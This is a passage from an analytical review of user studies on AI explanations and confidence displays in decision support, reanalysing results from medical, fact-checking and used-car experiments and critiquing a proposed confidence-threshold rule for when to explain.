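| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The explanations raised only people's confidence, although accuracy had plenty of room to improve. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. If that rate held, they could have done far better by accepting every answer, so even explanations that persuaded people to accept right and wrong answers alike should have helped. The explanations may have come too late, after people had already settled on an answer twice. People who started out more confident were also less willing to switch, with each extra point on the five-point confidence scale cutting the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by 42%.

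The same paper contains the strongest evidence in favor of explanations. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each answered ten LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six. The expert explanations came from the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
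| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 percentage points compared with showing the answer alone. About 16 of those points came from people following right advice more often and 8 from their correcting more of the wrong advice, so persuasion can't account for the whole gain. People who saw these explanations were also the only group more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time.

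The result is hard to square with the cost-benefit account in its simplest form. Vasconcelos and colleagues had given the reading questions of the 2021 experiment as a case where checking an explanation takes about as much effort as answering, which should leave little to gain. A written argument may instead have raised r, because a reader can compare it with the wording of the question. Nobody can do that so easily with a verbal description of abstract shapes. But the groups were small and there were only ten questions, so the size of the advantage needs confirming. (The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them.)

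### Finding the items where an explanation can help

On this evidence, the best items to explain below the confidence threshold are those that confuse the AI but not people. Cau and colleagues found six digits and six reviews of this kind, but a low confidence score doesn't distinguish them from items that confuse both.

Asking people how sure they feel would not reliably identify the difficult items. Participants reported low confidence on only 34.5% of the digits and 14.0% of the reviews that people usually got wrong. On the hard reviews, 211 of 284 participants were confident and mistaken. Cau and colleagues tested their items on 30 people beforehand to find out which were hard, and they know of no computational model that could predict this. A designer could run the same test on a sample of items where the AI has low confidence. If people working alone do little better than guessing on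 them, an explanation will need to supply something they don't already know, such as a relevant fact or a visible flaw in the AI's reasoning.

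## Explaining only when the AI is confident

The case for explaining only high-confidence advice is that an explanation can make a doubtful answer look sounder than it is. The position paper *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) points out that methods such as LIME explain the model's top answer without accounting for the model's uncertainty about it. A reader who sees clear reasons for an answer may forget that the model's confidence in it is only, say, 52%.

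The best evidence on explaining only when the AI is confident comes from the medical experiment by Khanna and colleagues, who recommend a version of this rule. They calculated the rule's value using data from groups that always saw explanations and groups that never did.

### The experiment with medical students

The 257 participants were students in their clinical years at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each worked through 15 cases from a bank of exam questions, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The paper calls these decisions diagnoses, but the questions asked which of five drugs was right. Students first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, then saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again. The advice was right 73.4% of the time. On ten similar questions without advice, the students got 61.7% right.

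One group saw a single recommendation and another saw the AI's top two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Two more groups saw the same two displays with a written explanation.

In this experiment, accuracy is the final probability that a student gave to the right drug. A student who raises that probability from 60% to 95% counts as much more accurate, but would have prescribed the same drug anyway.

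*AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft of the paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports average accuracy with and without explanations, both overall and split by whether the student's first answer was right.

| | AI right, without → with | AI wrong, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 87.4% → 93.7% | 14.3% → 9.4% |
| First answer right | 96.2% → 96.8% | 35.7% → 21.3% |
| First answer wrong | 74.6% → 88.4% | 4.9% → 3.6% |

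Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Almost all of the gain came from students who had first chosen the wrong drug, and most of the loss came from students who had first chosen the right one.

Hiding the explanation would have prevented only the smaller part of the harm from wrong advice. Students who started out right had placed about 80% on the right drug before getting wrong advice. The recommendation alone cut that to 35.7%, and the explanation cut it by another 14.4 points.

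### Measuring how much students trusted the AI

To find out whether students trusted the advice too much, Khanna and colleagues worked backward from each change of mind. They asked how accurate the AI would have to be for that change to be reasonable under Bayes' rule, and called the answer the implied accuracy. If x is the probability a student first gave the AI's drug, y the probability afterward, and m the implied accuracy, then

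m/(1 − m) = [(1 − x)/(4x)] · [y/(1 − y)].

The 4 comes from assuming that the AI's mistakes are spread evenly across the other four drugs. Suppose a student gives atorvastatin 40% and the AI then recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the student should raise that 40% to about 88%. A student who raises it to 95% is treating the AI as if it were right 88% of the time.

| | Implied accuracy without explanation | With explanation |
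|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Students treated advice as 10.9 points more accurate than it was even when it came without an explanation. With an explanation, the gap was 15.2 points, which is the figure Khanna and colleagues stress. The explanations raised trust in good and bad advice by similar amounts, about four points when the AI was right and three when it was wrong.

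The benchmark is flawed for judging a confidence rule because it uses the same 73% for every case. A student who sees that the AI is 95% sure and sensibly gives that advice extra weight can count as relying on it too much.

### Explanations beside probabilities

Showing probabilities did not protect students from persuasive explanations. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 points if they came with probabilities, but by only 3.1 points if they came with a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues suggest that people treat "70% or 30%" as a weak signal, then make up their minds once they read a fluent explanation.

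The implied accuracies fit this account. When the advice was wrong and came without an explanation, the implied accuracy was 71.7% for students who saw probabilities and 80.0% for those who saw a single recommendation, so the students who saw probabilities were more cautious. With an explanation, the difference nearly disappeared (79.7% and 78.6%).

However, the contrast in accuracy is uncertain, because the gap of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 3.2, calculated from the standard errors in the earlier draft. Students given a single recommendation also had less accuracy to lose. Without explanations, they placed only 10.4% on the right drug, against 18.2% for students given probabilities, and explanations reduced each figure by roughly a third. Students given explained probabilities still did slightly better than those given a single recommendation without an explanation (11.6% against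 10.4%), so these results don't support hiding the probabilities.

### What the rule is supposed to be worth

In the abstract of the earlier draft, Khanna and colleagues state that explaining only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold is worth 25–40% more than always explaining. This figure comes from a welfare calculation in which they weight the average effects of explanations when the AI is right and when it is wrong by how often each happens, then convert the result into money using 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and $11,000 per error.

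| Policy | Gain when AI is right | Loss when AI is wrong | Net gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always explain | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 points |
| Explain above 85% confidence | 5.4 | 0.4 | 3.8 points |
| Explain to less accurate students | 6.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 points |
| Explain only when the AI is right | 6.0 | 0 | 4.4 points |

By these figures, the confidence rule is 19% better than always explaining. The 25% figure is for the rule based on skill. Even the result in the last row, which no designer could achieve, is only 38% better than always explaining.

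The 3.8 points also depend on an undefended assumption that explanations add much more to right advice when the AI is confident. According to the draft's notes, the AI was more than 85% confident in 45% of cases and was right in 91% of those, so just over half of the right advice would come with an explanation under the rule. For the average gain over all right advice to reach 5.4 points, explanations would have to add 9.7 points to the right advice above the threshold and only about 1.4 to the right advice below it. The draft contains no breakdown by the AI's confidence that could support such a difference.

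A simpler explanation is an arithmetic error. Multiplying the average effects of 6.0 and 4.4 by 91% and 9% respectively gives almost exactly the 5.4 and 0.4 in the table. If Khanna and colleagues got the numbers that way, they counted the AI's accuracy twice and didn't account for the rule providing explanations in fewer than half of the cases.

The money is off too. A gain of 3.2 points on 500 million diagnoses at $11,000 each is $176 billion, and the draft has $1.76 billion. The same factor of 100 applies to every policy, so it doesn't change their order. (The conversion also treats a percentage point of probability as if it were a percentage point fewer errors, which it isn't.)

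The draft gives three different sets of effects: a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6 in the abstract, 6.3 and 4.9 in the main table, and 6.0 and 4.4 in the text below that table. In the newer version, from December 2025, Khanna and colleagues use 6.3 and 4.9. They now value always explaining at $1.82 billion and the confidence rule at $2.42 billion, which is 33% more. They value the rule based on skill at $2.59 billion, or 43% more by their count. But with the new effects, explaining all of the right advice and none of the wrong would be worth only about 40% more than always explaining. That is less than the gain claimed for the skill rule, which has to work without knowing which advice is right.

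The newer version also puts the threshold at the 85th percentile of the AI's confidence. Taken literally, this means the AI would explain its advice in only 15% of cases. Even if the AI were right in all of them and explanations raised students from 87.4% to complete certainty, the gain over all cases would be 1.9 points, well below the 3.3 points from always explaining. Perhaps the intended threshold is still 85% confidence.

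### When an explanation pays

The main table allows a simpler test of the rule. If an explanation adds g points when the AI is right and costs h when it is wrong, it pays on average wherever the AI is right more often than

h/(g + h) = 4.9/(6.3 + 4.9) = 44%.

This assumes that g and h are the same at every level of confidence. If they are, the figures from the draft show what the rule would gain and lose.

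| AI's confidence | Share of cases | AI right | Gain per case explained | Contribution to overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 85% | 45% | 91% | +5.3 points | +2.4 points |
| 85% or below | 55% | 59% | +1.7 points | +0.9 points |
| All | 100% | 73% | +3.3 points | +3.3 points |

Explaining only the confident advice would therefore lose 0.9 points compared with always explaining, because even below the threshold the AI was right 59% of the time, well above 44%. A threshold near 44% could still be useful with five drugs, because the AI's top choice may well have a probability of 40% or less. With only two possible answers, a well-calibrated AI's top choice would never have a probability below 44%, so the AI would explain all its advice.

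The high-confidence rule would be better only if the loss from explaining wrong advice below the threshold were more than 1.4 times the gain from explaining right advice there. Over all cases, the loss was 0.8 times the gain. But the estimate of the loss is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 8.6 points in the draft's appendix. If the loss were 8.6 points and the gain 6.0, the break-even point would rise to 59%, and explaining the low-confidence advice would make no difference.

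There are good reasons to doubt that the effects are constant across confidence levels. Explanations helped students most when the AI was right and they had been wrong. If the AI tends to be confident on cases that students also find easy, most of them will already have the right drug, so the gain above the threshold will be small and the high-confidence rule will look even worse. The loss could be larger or smaller above the threshold. It was largest among students who had started out right, and it is unknown whether they are more common among the AI's high-confidence mistakes or its low-confidence ones. The one direct comparison, by Cau and Spano, found about the same benefit from local explanations at high and low confidence, but only for correct advice.

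People may also react differently once the AI explains its advice only when it is confident. In the experiment, each student saw explanations on every case or on none, so they couldn't use the presence of an explanation to judge a particular case. Under the new rule, students who couldn't see the AI's confidence would learn that an explanation means the AI is sure. They might then trust wrong advice that comes with an explanation even more than they did in the experiment, and hesitate to follow good advice that comes without one.

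The accuracy measure may make explanations look more useful than they are. Suppose a student learns nothing from an explanation but moves 10 points onto the AI's drug, taking 2.5 from each of the others. Accuracy rises by 10 points if the AI is right and falls by only 2.5 if it is wrong, so persuading students without teaching them anything raises average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than 20% of the time. The average also doesn't count any harm that results if a doctor becomes too certain and skips a test or a second opinion.

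The break-even point also differs a good deal between groups of students.

| Group | Gain when AI is right | Loss when AI is wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 6.6 | 3.1 | 32% |
| Top two with probabilities | 6.0 | 6.6 | 52% |
| Less accurate but confident students | 14.9 | 3.7 | 20% |
| More accurate but unsure students | 3.6 | 12.4 | 78% |

The last row gives the strongest support for explaining only confident advice. These students did better than most before seeing any advice, yet spread their points widely. With an AI that is right 73% of the time, always explaining would lower their accuracy by 0.7 points, although the draft lists a net gain of 1.0. Explaining only when the AI is more than 85% confident would raise their accuracy by about 1.0 points, if the AI's accuracy on their cases followed the same pattern. However, the loss of 12.4 points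 has a standard error of 4.9, and a regression found no significant difference in how much explanations hurt more and less accurate students. A designer would want to see this result replicated before basing a rule on it.

Khanna and colleagues could test the rule more directly with their existing data by comparing the effect of explanations on cases above and below the threshold in the two groups that saw probabilities. They would then not have to assume that the effect is constant, but their estimate would be noisy because very few of the AI's mistakes came with high confidence.

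### Explanations of used-car prices

The experiment by Mishra and colleagues gives a second estimate of the two effects, on a task with two possible answers. 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, technical details and a verdict from GPT-5.1, and half also saw a written explanation. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

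| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Followed wrong advice | 60.0% | 62.3% |

Only the first of these increases was significant, but when Mishra and colleagues compared the two directly, they found no detectable difference (p = .39). The results therefore don't show that explanations helped people recognize right advice. People followed the AI somewhat more often, and because it was usually right, their share of correct decisions rose by about three percentage points.

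Taken at face value, these figures put the break-even point at 33%, so explaining would help at any confidence a calibrated AI could have on this task. The objection about rewarding certainty doesn't apply, because the figures count decisions, not probabilities. However, the experiment had no confidence scores, so it can't show whether explanations work differently on cars the AI is unsure about.

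Another display in the same experiment had effects closer to those that worried Khanna and colleagues. Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one from the photographs and one from the technical details. When the two agreed, people followed right advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) but corrected wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). Agreement didn't make the advice any more likely to be right, because the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed. The break-even point for this display is 58%, high enough for a confidence threshold to matter. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, which would remove the false reassurance.

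### Screening proposals without an answer key

For some decisions, nobody can say how often the AI is right. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, studied one such case in a field experiment with MIT Solve, a program that funds social ventures. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 health proposals should advance to the next round. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

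Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. The AI's rationale did not change how often screeners followed the AI when it passed a proposal or failed one on objective criteria, which screeners could check against the application. When the AI failed a proposal on subjective criteria, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often with a rationale than without one. The effect was similar for experts and non-experts.

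So an explanation's effect depended on what the reader could check, which is another reason to doubt that the effect is constant. A confidence threshold would be hard to use on the subjective criteria, because screeners can reasonably disagree about what is right, so there is nothing to calibrate the AI's confidence against.

A later analysis apparently used the judgment of four experts in place of an answer key. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the technology consultancy Okoone, recommendations alone brought screeners closer to the experts' verdicts, but adding rationales removed the improvement. Screeners let through fewer weak proposals but rejected more good ones. The post is a secondhand account without error rates, so it can't supply a break-even point. It does show a gap in the 44% calculation, which treats all mistakes as equally serious.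 A funder who would rather read a weak proposal than lose a good one should require the AI to be more confident before it explains a rejection than before it explains a pass.

### Other results with medical users

Two more medical studies had different results on whether explaining correct advice helps at all. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial with 111 medical students, found that misleading explanations made students significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. If correct explanations truly had no benefit, giving an explanation would not be justified at any confidence level short of certainty. However, a trial of that size could easily miss a gain of six points, so the two results may be compatible.

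Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the familiar pattern among lay users, who became more accurate with a language model's explanations when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced primary care physicians benefited in both cases, so a rule of explaining only when the AI is confident would have withheld useful explanations from them. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion first. The students in Khanna and colleagues' study gave a first answer before they saw any advice, so explanations might do more harm in a system that shows everything at once.

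## Explaining why the AI is unsure

Besides giving reasons to accept its answer, an AI can explain its doubt by giving reasons the answer might be wrong. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of explanation in a fact-checking experiment. One claim to be checked was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without ever producing as much energy as went into building it. A language model read two documents and judged the claim false, with 31% certainty.

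One document describes a meme that cut a quotation short. According to the full quotation, a windmill on a bad site may never generate as much energy as it took to build, but one on a good site can do so in three years or less. The other document reports that making wind turbines doesn't take more energy than they produce over their working lives.

An explanation of the verdict gives the three-year figure and the second document as reasons to call the claim false. A good explanation of the doubt would point to the word "could" in the claim, because the full quotation partly supports the claim when windmills are badly placed. The reader would then know to work out whether the claim is about some windmills or all of them.

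The explanation participants saw for the AI's doubt was less useful. It cited a sentence denying that a professor had said windmills will "never generate" the energy invested in them, and gave this as a reason to be more certain that the claim is false. It then gave the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as a reason to be less certain, because they match the claim. But those words come from the same sentence, where they are part of the denial. Such a match could well mislead a language model. If it did, the explanation is accurate about the model but gives the reader no good reason to doubt the verdict.

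### Expressing how unsure the AI is

Confidence scores and cautious phrases are simpler ways to express doubt, but they leave out its cause. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) argues that people find it hard to put a figure such as 73% into context. It also warns that phrases such as "I'm not sure" often don't reflect how uncertain the model is, and can make it seem more confident than it is, citing a 2025 paper by Steyvers and colleagues among other work.

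A designer could correct the mismatch by matching the phrase to the model's confidence, for example "I'm not sure" below 60% and "I'm fairly sure" from 60% to 90%. People who already see the score would learn nothing new from the phrase, but they might notice it more than the score. Warren and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim, Liao and colleagues in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance.

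Expressing uncertainty in numbers doesn't always work better than expressing it in words. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, nurses and shift planners often misread the ranges that showed how uncertain the AI's staffing forecasts were, and the display made them less confident in their decisions.

### How CLUE traces doubt to the evidence

Sun and colleagues developed a method called CLUE that looks in the evidence for the source of the AI's doubt. A language model is given a claim and two or three pieces of evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. CLUE then works in three stages.

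CLUE first measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities for the three verdicts:

u = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give an entropy of 0.39. Probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10% give 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.10, which occurs when all three verdicts are equally likely.

CLUE next finds the phrases that the model connected when it reached its verdict. A language model has many attention heads, which are sets of weights that determine how much each word draws on every other word. CLUE picks the last-layer head that matters most to the verdict. It then takes the texts in pairs: the claim with each of the two documents, and the documents with each other. For each pair, CLUE averages the attention between words in both directions and groups strongly connected words using a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks.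 Neighboring words in a group become a phrase. The result is a list of phrase pairs, each with one phrase from each text and a score for the strength of the connection.

A strong connection can be an agreement or a conflict, so a second language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) reads each pair in context and labels it "agree", "disagree" or "unrelated".

In the last stage, CLUE puts the three most strongly connected pairs into a prompt with three worked examples. The first model then generates a verdict and an explanation of how these agreements and conflicts affect its certainty. A second version also focuses the model's attention on the chosen phrases during generation. In 100 attention heads, it multiplies the weight of every word outside those phrases by 0.01 and rescales the result.

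The windmill example shows how this can go wrong. Two phrases can share most of their words but mean opposite things in context, and a phrase cut from a denial looks like agreement. Sun and colleagues found broken phrases and wrong labels when they inspected the output by hand.

They also tested whether the explanations reflect what makes the model uncertain. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into the text, measured how much the model's entropy changed, and checked whether the new explanation mentioned the added word. A faithful explanation should mention the words that change the entropy most. Across three models and two sets of 600 claims, the correlation between the change in entropy and whether the word was mentioned was −0.03 to −0.13 when they simply asked the model to explain its uncertainty, and 0.02 to 0.10 with the second version of CLUE. This is an improvement, but a correlation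 of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The explanations also mentioned at most 44% of the phrase pairs that CLUE had selected.

Twelve people then ranked three explanations, two from CLUE and one ordinary, for each of 40 claims. They put a CLUE explanation first for overall quality 68% of the time and the ordinary one first 33% of the time. These figures appear to combine the two CLUE explanations. If so, random rankings would put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time, though Sun and colleagues describe the results as a consistent preference for CLUE. The preference was somewhat clearer for helpfulness, at 73%. The ranking study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

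### Doubt and verdict explanations compared

Warren and colleagues tested CLUE's explanations on 208 online participants. (Chapter 7 of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints their paper, so the two report the same experiment.) Each participant assessed eight claims and could open both documents with a click. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and certainty. In addition, 70 participants saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, 69 saw an explanation of its verdict, and 69 saw only a sentence restating both.

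Participants had five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. In early trials, which had asked them to choose true or false, people had concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. Because participants in the final version did not judge the claims themselves, the experiment has no accuracy figure in the usual sense. The closest substitute is to count a choice as appropriate when the participant used a right verdict or declined a wrong one. The last row of the table shows this measure, calculated from the published averages.

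| | Doubt explained | Verdict explained | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Used verdicts with certainty above 50% | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Used verdicts with certainty below 50% | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| Appropriate choices | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how much they used the AI's verdicts (p = .164). The type of explanation also did not significantly affect how people responded to right and wrong advice, or to high and low certainty.

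Explaining the doubt only when the AI is unsure would affect the low-certainty verdicts. People who saw the doubt explained used 45.7% of those verdicts, slightly more than the 43.8% in the group that saw only the score. They look more careful only when compared with people who saw the verdict explained, the same weak comparison as in the 2021 experiment. With about 70 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect in either direction. The averages are also split by whether the advice was right and by how certain the AI was, but not by both at once, so they don't show how people handled advice that was both uncertain and wrong.

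The certainty scores also gave no indication of whether the AI was right, because Warren and colleagues balanced the eight claims so that it was right on half of the high-certainty claims and half of the low-certainty ones. Participants still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and only 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. Favoring the high-certainty verdicts could not improve their choices on these claims, though it would have helped with a well-calibrated AI.

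The scores were also easy to misread. Warren and colleagues based them on entropy, so a score can be low even when the AI gives its verdict a high probability. For example, if the score is 1 minus the entropy, with entropy scaled so that an even split counts as 1, then 31% certainty means that the AI gave its verdict a probability of about 82%. With two possible verdicts, the one the AI favors can't have a probability below 50%. But a reader could take 31% certainty to mean a 31% chance of being right and conclude that the opposite verdict was more likely. Some of the caution at low certainty may therefore have come from misreading the score.

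Access to the documents probably reduced the effect of the explanations, because participants who saw no explanation could check the evidence themselves. In the group that saw only the score, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% of those who saw an explanation of the doubt and 57% of those who saw one of the verdict. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. An explanation of doubt might matter more where checking is harder, for example when the evidence runs to hundreds of pages.

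Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the restated score (3.8 and 3.9 on a five-point scale, against 3.3). But some of those who read explanations of the AI's uncertainty found them contradictory and hard to follow. This is partly unavoidable, because explaining mixed evidence means giving reasons for and against the same verdict. The researchers had lightly edited the explanations for length and structure, so CLUE's raw output might have done worse.

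### Five experts and nine blood cells

An explanation of doubt can also point to missing information. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) describe a 71-year-old man who smokes and drinks but is otherwise healthy. Their model wrongly predicted lung cancer, with an uncertainty score of 0.916. The entry "Smoker: yes" contributed 0.48 to this score, more than any other entry shown. An oncologist who saw the breakdown concluded that a doctor would need to know how much the man smokes, not just whether he does. Designers hope for this kind of response because it leads to a question someone can answer.

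To produce the score, the model compresses each patient's data into a few features and then rebuilds the original data from them. Each entry adds to the uncertainty according to how badly the model rebuilds it, weighted by its importance for the prediction. These contributions add up exactly to the score, whereas CLUE's written explanations can leave out phrases that CLUE selected. For images, the method highlights the doubtful area, such as the unusual shape of a cell's nucleus.

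The researchers tried these explanations with five medical experts on nine images of blood cells. The AI was right and fairly certain on three images, wrong and uncertain on three, and wrong but fairly certain on three. The experts saw the prediction and the uncertainty score and rated how much they agreed. They agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses (40%).

Wang, Duell and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not sufficient to prevent overreliance. This is fair, since experts can see a score and still accept a wrong prediction. But the study can't show whether the scores reduced overreliance, because nobody worked without them. Also, half of the 30 responses were to wrong predictions with low uncertainty, where the score gave the experts a reason to agree.

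The 40% is a very rough estimate. If the 30 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 25% to 58%. But they weren't independent, because each expert gave six of them and each image received five. The result would also be 12 out of 30 if two experts accepted every wrong prediction and three rejected them all. A study this small can find problems and suggest what to test, but it can't establish how common overreliance is among specialists.

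After seeing the highlighted areas, the experts reported whether their confidence in the prediction had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Confidence tended to rise when the AI was right and fall when it was wrong and uncertain. When the AI was wrong but fairly certain, the results were mixed, with confidence rising in four responses. In all four, the experts explained that the AI's doubts matched their own, although shared doubt is a reason to look again.

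The experts did not give a new answer after seeing the explanation, so the study did not measure whether explanations changed their accuracy. The study also had no images on which the AI was right but uncertain. Such cases can be common under a confidence-adaptive policy, as they were in the 2021 review tasks. An explanation that lowers people's confidence in all uncertain predictions would look successful in the blood-cell study but could lead them to reject many correct predictions in practice.

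### A general warning about the model

A simpler alternative is to describe the model's usual weaknesses without examining each case. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) tested a warning that the model "may fail on satire, ambiguous framing, or unfamiliar events". The warning was the same for every news item, whatever the AI's confidence.

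Seventy people judged whether 25 short news items were true or fake, first alone and then after seeing one of five displays. The AI was wrong about 10 of them. The best comparison is between two displays that revealed highlighted words step by step, one with the warning and one without.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI before seeing its advice | 64.3% | 56.3% |
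| Agreed with right advice at the end | 94.3% | 87.6% |
| Agreed with wrong advice at the end | 58.6% | 52.1% |
| Final accuracy | 73.1% | 71.7% |

Final agreement was lower with the warning, by almost the same amount for right and wrong advice, so discrimination stayed at about 36 percentage points. Accuracy was slightly lower, as expected from the algebra of agreement.

People in the warning condition agreed with the AI 6.6 points less often overall, but the warning may not have caused this. They had already agreed with it 8 points less often before they saw any advice. With the warning, people switched to wrong advice slightly more often (in 27.1% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 22.1% without it).

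In Yao's statistical models, which account for people's first answers, the warning had no clear effect on agreement with wrong advice. The odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.54 to 1.61), where 1 means no difference. Among people who had first disagreed with right advice, the odds of accepting it were lower with the warning (odds ratio 0.35), but the interval, 0.11 to 1.12, also includes 1. The thesis is weak evidence that a general warning helps people reject wrong advice, and it gives some reason to worry that a warning could also make them reject right advice. A warning that appears only at low confidence might work differently, because people would not see it on every item and get used to it.

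### Choosing the explanation by the kind of doubt

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that CLUE covers only doubt that comes from conflicts in the evidence. A model can also be unsure because it has too little evidence or has never learned about the subject. If CLUE still selected three pairs of phrases in such a case, the explanation could attribute the doubt to a conflict that has little to do with it.

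*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the type of explanation according to the kind of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, as when similar patients have different diagnoses. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, as when a patient is unlike anyone in the training data.

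One way to separate the two is to train several models and compare their predictions. In the example below, two models each estimate the probability that a review is positive.

| Review | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and criticism in equal measure | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Written in unfamiliar slang | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The average confidence is the same, so a confidence threshold would treat the reviews alike. The models agree that the mixed review is a toss-up, but each is certain about the slang and they contradict each other. If H is entropy measured in bits, then

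epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average H(each prediction).

The average prediction of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit for both reviews. On the mixed review, each model's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. On the slang review, each model's own prediction has an entropy of zero, so all the uncertainty is epistemic.

In Zhu and colleagues' rule, the system first checks epistemic uncertainty. If it is high, the system replaces the usual explanation with a message that the model lacks relevant training. If it is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, the system shows a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to differ for the answer to change. In their version, this is the most similar training example with a different label. If both kinds of uncertainty are low, the system shows how much each attribute contributed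 to the answer.

The reason for the rule is that counterfactuals are easiest to find where cases with different labels lie close together. Lists of important attributes are less stable there, because a tiny change in the case can change the list.

Zhu and colleagues tested this computationally, without human participants, on ten tabular datasets and on images of handwritten digits. With one measure of aleatoric uncertainty, more ambiguous cases had closer counterfactuals on all ten tabular datasets, with rank correlations from −0.45 to −0.89. With a measure based on many decision trees, the correlations were mostly weaker, and they were positive on two datasets. Lists of important attributes were usually less stable for more ambiguous cases, as expected.

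Stable explanations and close counterfactuals don't necessarily improve decisions. For an ambiguous loan application, the closest counterfactual might be a nearly identical applicant who received the opposite decision. This would show that the case is borderline, but so would a confidence score near 50%, and the reader can't tell from either one which answer is right.

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty could be more useful for finding cases that confuse the AI but not people. A mixed review (aleatoric) is likely to divide human readers too, while a review in slang the AI doesn't know (epistemic) may be obvious to anyone who uses it. If this holds generally, people should do better on their own where epistemic uncertainty is high than where aleatoric uncertainty is high, even when the AI's confidence is the same. An experimenter could check this by having people judge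 both kinds of items without advice, before testing which explanation to show with them.

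## Choosing explanations by the user's trust or by a learned policy

Under a confidence threshold, two people who see the same answer at 60% confidence get the same screen, even if one accepts nearly everything the AI recommends and the other rejects nearly everything. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason instead chose explanations based on the user's trust in the AI. They report higher accuracy, which the 2021 experiment did not find for its confidence rule.

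### A rule based on trust

Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and then gave a final answer. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and this rating determined what they saw on the next problem. If the rating was below 5, they also saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer. If it was above 8, they also saw a counter-argument with reasons the answer might be wrong. Otherwise, they saw only the answer and the score.

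| | Science questions | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | People with a university degree | Doctors |
| Possible answers | 2 | 4 |
| People alone | 67% right | 74% right |
| Participants per group | 30 | 20 |

The researchers simulated the AI by drawing a confidence score between 50% and 95% for each problem and then making the answer right with that probability. This AI was well calibrated by design and right 71% of the time. For the science questions, they also built an overconfident version, which was right 64% of the time. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for both.

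Trust predicted well which kind of mistake people were about to make. When doctors disagreed with the AI at first, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. A trust rating therefore indicates whether a user is likely to accept too much or too little advice, while a low confidence score only indicates that the AI may be wrong. A designer can use the trust rating to choose an explanation that counters the user's tendency.

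### What the reported gains cover

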